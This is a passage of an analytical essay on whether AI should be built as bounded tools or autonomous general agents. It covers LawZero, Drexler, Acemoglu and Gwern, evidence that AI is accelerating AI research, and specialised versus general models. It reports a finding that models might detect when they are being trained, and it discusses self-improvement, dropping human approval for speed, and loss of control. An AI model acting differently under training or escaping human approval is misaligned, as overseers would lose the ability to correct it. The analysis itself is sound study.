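LawZero has so far published mainly theory. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that separates claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. When LawZero announced the work in July, it was still proposing experiments to test the paper's assumptions.

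Its researchers disturbed the internal signals of existing language models (Llama, Olmo and Qwen) while the models processed a chosen sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. This matters for safety because developers use one of these types of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to notice when it is being trained. But the experiment doesn't test whether Scientist AI would work.

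LawZero now has much more money to find out. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable essay from November 2026. It had about 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing power, which it needed to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. LawZero would spend the money on a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to Soltys (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

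Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail for other companies' models. It would estimate how likely an action by Claude or Gemini is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that the organisation might eventually produce an alternative to those models but had not settled on a final product.

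A guardrail is a sensible place to start because it could be useful long before Scientist AI can compete with a frontier model. But it depends on other companies continuing to build the agents Bengio warned about. If it worked well, it might also make those companies more comfortable giving their agents greater autonomy.

### Drexler's services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from how engineers develop AI. They usually build a system to do a particular task and deliver a result with limited time and resources. Drexler calls such a system a service. A translation service may require a great deal of knowledge about the world, but its job ends when it has translated the text.

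Drexler argued for a model he called "comprehensive AI services", in which enough services could together do everything people want from a general agent. The most important service would be developing new ones. If a hospital needed a system to plan its operating theatres, AI tools would help engineers design, train and test it. The collection would then have general capability, although no single system in it would need broad, long-term goals of its own.

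Drexler also expected AI to automate AI research and so improve very quickly. He thought separate services could propose designs, train them and compare the results while people decided what to adopt, whereas many earlier writers had imagined a single agent rewriting itself. His model therefore limits the autonomy of AI systems but not the pace of their improvement. A strict version of Suleyman's rule against self-improvement would forbid much of what Drexler considered normal and safe.

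The industry has developed partly as Drexler expected. People give AI systems many bounded tasks, and MAI-DxO divides a diagnosis between several roles. But a few general models now do work that his account suggests many more specialised systems would do.

Long projects are harder for his model. Someone or something has to divide the work into services, pass results between them and notice when the plan has gone wrong. People doing this would limit the speed of the whole system, but if another AI system does it, the whole may start to behave like a general agent even though none of its parts would alone.

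Aguirre favors this modular approach but does not expect engineers to adopt it just because it is safer. A collection of understandable parts may take more engineering effort than one enormous network, so he wants legal limits on computing power that would make the modular approach the more practical choice. Drexler, by contrast, thought engineers already had good reasons to build bounded services.

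### Acemoglu's economic critique

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, makes an argument that would matter even if AGI were perfectly safe. In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), he describes four choices whose outcomes people in the industry tend to treat as inevitable. Companies can pursue AGI or build tools for people, automate workers' tasks or give workers new abilities, and make all-purpose or domain-specific models. Countries can compete over AI or cooperate. Acemoglu thinks the industry has chosen wrongly each time, and that each choice encourages the others. For instance, a company that expects its model to match people at everything has little reason to design tools that help them.

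His economic explanation is that these choices suit the companies' owners. Technology companies know how to make money from automation and targeted advertising, but the market for tools that make workers more capable is less clear. They also collect huge amounts of personal data without paying for it, which in effect subsidises their approach. Their customers also have reasons to prefer automation, since American managers often have poor relations with their workers and want to depend on them less, and the tax system favours spending on machines over wages.

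Acemoglu also blames the belief that machines should surpass people, and thinks it may matter even more than the economics. He suspects that it often hides a wish for a few people to rule everyone else. The influence of this belief is much harder to establish than that of the economics, because an executive who cares only about profit would make similar choices.

Acemoglu points out that a different approach has succeeded before. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined people and computers thinking together, and work in that spirit led to the mouse, hypertext and the internet. These technologies eventually made companies very rich, so tools that help people can be profitable. But the US government paid for Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, which fits Acemoglu's view that private companies may not develop such tools without outside help. He proposes a tax on digital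 advertising, a market in which companies pay for data, and a tax system that favours automation less. He was still calling for "pro-worker AI" in MIT's *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (2026).

The weakest part of Acemoglu's case is the link he draws between how general a system is and whether it replaces workers. A narrow system that reads X-rays could replace a radiologist, while a general assistant could help a nurse do work that once required a doctor. Acemoglu also doubts that a general model can easily provide deep expertise, but most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from the general models inside it. His argument about who benefits from automation is stronger, and it does not depend on his argument for domain-specific models.

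### Why companies might not choose restraint

Aguirre expects companies to pursue autonomous general AI because it could replace workers, which would be worth far more than helping them. Each company also fears that a competitor will build it first, and governments have the same fear about other countries. He therefore relies on legal limits.

Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, gives a similar account of the companies but has less faith in governments. He accepts that shareholders, profits and the race between companies constrain the people in charge. He notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave the United Nations Security Council warnings very similar to his own, while their companies kept moving quickly towards AI that improves itself. Although the companies ask for regulation, he doubts that governments will impose it in time, and he urges researchers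 to leave the companies. Bengio has an interest in this advice because LawZero needs to recruit such researchers. Still, his observation about the executives suggests that understanding the danger has not been enough to make them slow down.

Drexler's expectation is the most convenient because it requires no new law and no sacrifice. It is also the one that the coding assistant most directly challenges, because ordinary engineering produced every version of that product and the result was an autonomous general system.

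### A test case: finding a drug

All four views depend on the premise that tools can deliver most of AI's benefits. Medicine is a good test case because Aguirre, Acemoglu and Suleyman all use medical examples, and LawZero (2025) expects Scientist AI to help with drug discovery. The table divides the work into five simplified steps.

| Step | What a bounded tool can do | What seems to need broad planning |
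|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the body | Search papers and genetic data, and estimate whether blocking a protein would help | Comparing biology, patients' needs, existing drugs and cost |
| Find a molecule that acts on it | Propose molecules and predict how they bind | Very little once the target is fixed |
| Improve the molecule | Predict toxicity, absorption and ways to make it | Deciding which weaknesses are acceptable |
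| Test it in cells and animals | Design experiments, control equipment and analyse results | Deciding what to try next and when to give up |
| Test it in people | Suggest doses, find suitable patients and look for side effects | Coordinating hospitals, regulators and patients over several years |

The system that Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026 belongs in the second row, where narrow AI is at its best. The planning in the right-hand column needs much wider knowledge, but it doesn't need a machine that pursues the goal alone. Scientists and managers already do this planning, and they could ask a general model for advice at each stage. The example therefore supports Aguirre and Bengio's view, which allows a broad system that only advises, better than Acemoglu's preference for domain-specific models.

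Keeping people in charge would slow the work, particularly in the fourth row. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems that form hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to start again. ARIA thinks these systems could greatly accelerate discovery, although it saw only early signs of this in June 2026. If a scientist has to approve every round, a laboratory that finishes one at midnight has to wait until morning. The delay matters less in the final step, because a drug's effects on patients take time to appear, however quickly researchers plan the trial.

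Drug discovery is a fairly easy test for the premise, since its slowest stage would be slow with or without autonomy. Defending computers against a fast attack is harder, because a defender who waits for approval may lose. Even in medicine, a company that let its laboratory run all night could test more molecules than a competitor whose laboratory had to wait for approval. So even if autonomy is unnecessary for finding a drug, it may help one company find it first, and that advantage is enough to create the competitive pressure Aguirre describes.

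## The case for continuing to build general capability

Companies build general AI partly because of competition, but also because their leaders think it is the most useful kind. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. He said the company had begun to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, which he expected to speed up scientific discovery and make people much richer. Other leaders want to build assistants that would need to know about many subjects to be of much use. In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he wanted to turn Gemini into a universal assistant that could plan and act for people on any device. Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals.

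By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were putting more emphasis on AI that does AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which co-founder Jack Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in mid-2026, discusses "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision. OpenAI aims to have this researcher by March 2028 and hopes it will make advanced AI cheaper, help to solve alignment and strengthen defences against dangerous AI. The company adds that these benefits don't necessarily make rapid self-improvement desirable.

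There are five main arguments for building general capability. Skills from one field may improve a model's work in others, one model can serve many markets, and the hardest scientific problems span several fields. AI that does AI research could speed up everything else, and less careful developers may take the lead if careful ones stop.

### Shared skills and shared costs

A model that learns to program also learns to break a problem into parts, keep track of details and notice mistakes. If these skills also help it with law or chemistry, which researchers call transfer, a company that trains one model on many fields may get better results in each field than a company that trains on only one. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. This is an example of transfer between closely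 related skills, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing the program. It doesn't show that learning to program makes a model better at medicine.

Gains from reinforcement learning seem to transfer less well to tasks with no clear right answer. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how far these gains extend by asking models to design new evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

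The shortage of clear answers in fields such as medicine is a good reason to doubt that training on code will produce sound judgement about everything, but it is a weak reason to prefer specialists. A model trained only on medicine would face the same shortage and have less other knowledge to draw on. The more serious problem with transfer is that developers can't limit it to the skills they want. A model that becomes good at programming may also become good at breaking into computers, even if its developer only wanted it to help people write software.

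A general model spreads its development cost across many products. If it costs $500 million to develop and supports ten products, each has to recover an average of $50 million. A model built for one market at the same cost would have to recover all of it there. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on another advantage of general models. Bostrom thought that a modern economy contained too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was finished.

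Sales also pay for the next model. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 he had data for, it was growing eightfold a year.

However, only one developer needs to build a general model for many companies to share its cost. Microsoft can sell products that run on OpenAI's models, and a small firm can adapt an open-weight model without paying for pre-training. Todd also notes that open-source competition pushes prices down, so a developer may not recover its costs even if its model is very useful. Cost sharing explains why a few companies sell general models to everyone else, but not why every large company should build its own.

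### Problems that cross fields

Suppose a chemist finds a promising new electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside a battery. Factories may be unable to handle it safely, or making it may require a metal that only one country sells. A chemistry model could miss both problems, while a model that also knew about manufacturing and trade might identify them before anyone spent years on the material. Anthropic also expects skills to transfer between fields, and thinks that an AI capable of automating AI research would have skills that could begin to revolutionise other sciences.

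But as with drug discovery, a team of specialists can ask a general model for advice without letting it run the project. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence cannot show what a drug does over decades of use. Problems that cross fields are therefore a good reason to build general models, but more as advisers than as agents.

### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

In an essay first published in 2016, Gwern explained why companies might not stop at AI that only advises people. He was replying to Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. In Karnofsky's description, a tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and shows the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought developers could easily choose to build the tool.

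Gwern first argues that users gain by letting the system act. People want directions only so that they can arrive somewhere, and reading and approving advice takes them time. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time that a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. This is a version of Amdahl's law from computing. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a rapid trading system, so even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double its speed.

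As AI gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed to finish a job. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check saves a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes, and skipping the check makes the whole job about 12 times faster.

People may also stop contributing much when they work with AI systems. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of chess programs. Players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later chose between moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

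Gwern's other argument is that acting makes a system better at answering questions. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so in principle it can match any tool, provided that it has learned when other actions don't help. In many cases it should do better, because it can make useful choices at several stages:

- While it works on a question, it can concentrate on the most relevant material, spend longer on hard parts and consult a database.
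- While it learns, it can ask for the examples that would teach it most.
- When it designs another network, it can test different structures and settings and keep the best.
- In the outside world, it can run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one.

A system can learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material melts, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an error of at most ε. If the measurements are taken at random temperatures, the number it needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If it can choose each temperature, it can test the middle of the remaining range and discard half each time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) measurements. For an error of one thousandth, that means about ten measurements instead of roughly a thousand. Real problems rarely divide so neatly, but the same principle applies.

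AlphaGo is a more realistic example. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became much better than any human after it played against itself and explored positions that people had never reached.

### Which parts later agents have borne out

Gwern's economic argument has held up well, at least in software. Programmers have moved from accepting suggested lines of code to giving agents whole tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, also says that companies are trying to build agents because users want them. Anthropic has encountered the delay that Amdahl's law predicts. Its agents produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change.

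The argument about intelligence has partly held up. Current models improve their answers by working longer on hard questions, searching the web, and running code to see whether it works. Agents can also design experiments. But developers still begin by training a network to predict a huge body of existing material, and much of what later training builds on comes from this step. People still choose most of the important research goals.

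Nobody has shown that tools must always lose to agents. Gwern's proof shows that an ideal agent can do at least as well as a tool, but not that the gain will always justify the cost or danger. AlphaFold was extremely useful even though it only returned predictions. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, and acknowledges that Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically.

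Gwern also uses "action" both for choices that give a model no power over anything outside itself, such as which part of an image to examine, and for choices that do, such as sending emails or releasing software. Most of his examples of actions that improve answers are of the first, harmless kind. A developer could let a model search, calculate and test programs on an isolated computer, but require a person to approve anything that affected the outside world. This would keep much of the gain in intelligence but lose some of the speed.

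### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The argument from automated research has by far the most evidence. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, which Anthropic suspects is also too high.

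Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the eightfold increase implies coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. In a METR survey (2026), people reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR gave reasons to suspect that even this was too high.

Anthropic has also tested its models on parts of the research process:

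| Task | Earlier result | Later result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make code that trains a small model run faster | About 3 times faster (May 2025) | About 52 times faster (April 2026) | The gain depends on how slow the original code is |
| Complete the most open-ended coding tasks without correction | About 26 per cent (late 2025) | 76 per cent (May 2026) | Another copy of Claude judges success |
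| Suggest a better next step than a researcher took | 51 per cent (November 2025) | 64 per cent (April 2026) | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher took a detour |

A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code in the first task four times faster, so Claude was already much better than people at this well-defined work. The last row is weaker evidence of good judgement, because when Anthropic tested the models on 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, their suggestions were better than that choice only about 20 per cent of the time.

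In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They proposed and ran every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

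### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These figures each cover only part of the work, but METR tried to estimate the effect on progress as a whole. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

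METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the historical rate, and would by itself make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

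The estimate is fairly uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question of how much AI contributed.

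Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had been too cautious in public. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

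Doubling the rate of progress probably requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, that efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

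Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour *L* and experiment compute *C* matter equally, so efficiency improves at a rate proportional to √(*L* × *C*). With *C* unchanged, improving two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but this is not strong confirmation, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the equal weights are an assumption.

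### From benchmark tasks to real research

METR also measures the difficulty of the tasks that models can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model should complete successfully half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need much less than ten hours to do a task that takes a person ten.

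According to Anthropic, these horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit its existing tasks could measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer tasks to its tests, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

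Equal multiples on this scale don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The more recent growth is more impressive than the early growth because it took place where difficulty rises faster with task length.

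Agents look less capable in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined how agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

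In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal records from OpenAI and Google with forecasts that extend METR's trend. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that AI capability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply.

His comparison is a good reason not to assume that an agent can run a month-long project because it passes long benchmark tasks. It is a weaker argument against the claim that agents speed up research, because a researcher can give several agents short tasks at once. AI can therefore do most of the work even if people lead every project. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research division was already running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese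 account of the company's data.

The main objection to automated research is that it would speed up the dangers along with the benefits. Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will also do safety work. That helps only if safety work speeds up at least as much as capability work, but companies can measure a program's speed much more easily than a model's safety.

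### A product that helps to build the next one

A developer with a better coding model can sell it to programmers and also use it to write training software, run experiments and find faults. The sales pay for more chips, which allow more experiments, so the same product increases both labour and compute in Cotra's formula. A better medical model helps hospitals but does very little to help its developer build another model.

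An AI company that gave up coding and research ability could no longer automate its own research, while competitors that still could would move further ahead. It would lose much less if it gave up medicine and law but kept coding. It would forgo the income from those markets and whatever its model could have learned from them, but it could still automate its research. Breadth helps a company move fast mainly because it includes coding and research ability and brings in income to buy the chips they need.

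A specialised company could rent a coding agent from a competitor, as Microsoft can with OpenAI's models, but it would probably have to wait for the best ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the leading companies use stronger models internally before releasing them. METR's higher estimate of acceleration also partly reflects these internal models. When progress accelerates, a delay of a few months leaves the specialised company further behind.

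This also exposes a weakness in judging a system's safety by its subject matter. An AI that did only AI research couldn't diagnose a patient or draft a contract, so it would be about as narrow by subject as AlphaFold. Yet it could design a better medical model, a better legal model and a better version of itself. Anthropic expects that if such a system no longer needed human researchers, the pace of progress would depend largely on available compute. A company could truthfully describe such a system as domain-specific, even though it would be among the most consequential that anyone could build.

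### If only the careful developers stop

Anthropic says a slower pace would probably be good if it gave people more time to prepare, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. But the company thinks that if only one developer paused, little would change except who leads. If the least careful developers caught up as a result, everyone might be less safe. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if others at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

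But every company can use this argument. Each can believe that it is more careful than its competitors, and outsiders often lack the evidence to tell which of them is right. A careful leader may also help the others catch up if its research spreads. Anthropic, for example, told METR that it had redacted information because releasing it could accelerate other developers.

Even if the argument is right, it only justifies staying near the frontier. It doesn't justify giving models more autonomy, though a company that required approval for important actions might lose customers who wanted faster agents. A careful company would also have to use its lead differently from a less careful one. A three-month lead makes people safer only if the company is willing to use some of that time for tests that might delay its next model.

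## Will customers and performance favour specialised systems?

Customers, as well as the leaders of AI companies, decide what kind of AI the world uses. A bank that wants to sort complaints will buy whatever does the job reliably and cheaply, whether or not its supplier hopes to build superintelligence. If customers usually end up choosing specialised systems, the industry could specialise without its leaders intending it, and without the self-restraint that Aguirre doubts companies will show.

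AI companies will turn to specialised systems only if these are better or cheaper than general ones at the work customers pay for, and stay that way long enough to repay the cost of making them.

### Why buyers might want specialists

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but people still think of as ordinary technologies. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Training a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the recent progress in generative AI has been invention.

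They also expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises their evidence that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. If so, much of the remaining work is specific to each field. A legal tool, for example, needs access to case law and a way to check citations. But this supports specialised products more than specialised models, because the legal tool could still run on a general model such as GPT.

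Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA predict in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that AI agents will come to rely on small language models. They call a model small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds quickly enough for one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

They argue that an agent breaks a job into many requests to a language model, most of them repetitive, such as choosing a tool or summarising a standard document. The surrounding software usually needs each answer in one exact format, so a model trained on only that format may be more dependable than one trained on dozens. It is also much cheaper, since running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion, and fine-tuning the smaller model takes only a few hours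 of chip time.

The agent can also supply the training data. The NVIDIA researchers suggest that a company start with a large model, record its requests and answers, remove private information and sort the requests into groups. It can then fine-tune a small model on each group, usually with 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and keep the large model for the remaining requests. The researchers estimated that small models could handle about 60 per cent of the requests made by MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company. They put the share at 40 per cent for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70 per cent for Cradle, which operates programs through the screen. They based these estimates on their judgement of how the agents work and did not replace the models and measure the results.

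Suppose a company spends $100 on equally priced requests to a large model, then moves 60 per cent of them to a model that costs a tenth as much. Its bill falls to $46. The large model's seller loses 60 per cent of its income from this customer but still receives $40 of the $46.

The NVIDIA researchers accept that a large model usually understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks, but they argue that fine-tuning can make the small model good enough. They are less sure about cost, because a cloud provider can keep its chips busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own small model may be idle for most of the night and the company has to pay people to maintain it. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends using small models by default and large ones for complex reasoning, long documents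 and judgements that affect safety.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that general AI is the wrong goal. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. They think people only seem to have general intelligence because they rarely notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays poorly compared with a computer. They would rather build systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any particular useful task, and would judge a system by how fast it learns rather than how much it already knows.

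Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists mainly because resources are limited. A model that learns many tasks has less capacity for each, and learning one task can make it worse at another, a problem called negative transfer. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. They argue that competition should then favour specialists, because buyers will abandon systems that are too expensive or inaccurate for their own field.

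The theorem gives this argument little support because it covers every possible problem, including those with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks customers pay for have a lot in common. The point about resources is stronger, but it applies to a specialist and a generalist with the same budget. A frontier developer can spend so much more than a medical software company that the developer's model may be better at medicine even though medicine is a small part of what it learns.

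Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a general model could match a specialist if it developed specialised parts and sent each request to the right ones. Many large models already do something like this. A customer would still buy one general model from one company.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised system with a later general one. OpenAI adapted o1, a general reasoning model, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The adapted version, o1-ioi, had extra reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems.

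Engineers also designed a strategy for the contest. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Other software ran these programs on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs and ranked the groups. The system then submitted programs from the top-ranked groups, up to the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

Specialisation helped. On CodeForces, a website for programming contests, o1 was rated 1673, above 89 per cent of competitors. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, above 98 per cent. At the Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. It would have scored about 156 if it had chosen its submissions at random.

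OpenAI then tested o3, a later general model, without the special strategy. It reached a rating of 2724 on CodeForces, above 99.8 per cent of competitors. On the Olympiad problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions, it scored about 396 points, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. For each problem, o3 produced about a thousand answers, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check a faster one, which replaced part of the engineers' strategy.

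The comparison between specialisation and generality was unfair, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and a contest strategy might have improved o3 as well. But the reason would not have mattered to a customer who had paid for the specialised model and saw a general one overtake it within months.

Engineers soon applied such strategies to open-weight models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) again generated many programs, grouped them and ranked them. This made gpt-oss-120b the first open-weight model to reach the gold medal standard on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a more thorough approach that combines specialised training with repeated attempts to improve each answer. Specialisation no longer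 set the record, but it helped models that anyone could download reach a standard previously met only by private models.

These results are compatible with Goldfeder and colleagues' view of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods using more computing power tend to beat those relying on human knowledge of a field. They agree with Sutton, but argue that a system can benefit from training only on proteins even if it needs no human knowledge about them. In OpenAI's study, a general model made the engineers' knowledge of contests unnecessary, but o1-ioi improved with extra programming practice alone, so concentrating on programming can still help.

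### Mathematics and finance

Olympiad mathematics followed a similar course. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point below gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system needed up to three days for some of them. A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points on the new problems. They read the questions in ordinary English and finished within the human contestants' time limit.

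The problems were different in the two years, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the general models also needed much less help. In 2026, systems based on general models solved open research problems. Lean, a specialised tool, remained more useful than the specialised model because a general model can write a proof in Lean and have a computer check it.

An older case from finance suggests that private data may not protect companies from competition by general models. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. The financial half included documents that Bloomberg had collected over decades. The model did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size. But within months GPT-4, on which OpenAI had spent far more, beat it on several of the same tests, including judging the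 tone of financial news and answering questions about company accounts. BloombergGPT kept an advantage on some narrower tasks, but this was a modest benefit for the expense of training a model.

### Diagnosis

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a different kind of specialised system because it runs on existing general models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how the company tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025.

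Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system could then ask questions, order medical tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case released findings only on request. If the journal had not reported the result of a requested test, this model generated a plausible one, so that a missing result would not be a clue. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one, and counted it as correct if any difference would hardly have affected treatment. Microsoft also estimated the cost of the visits and tests.

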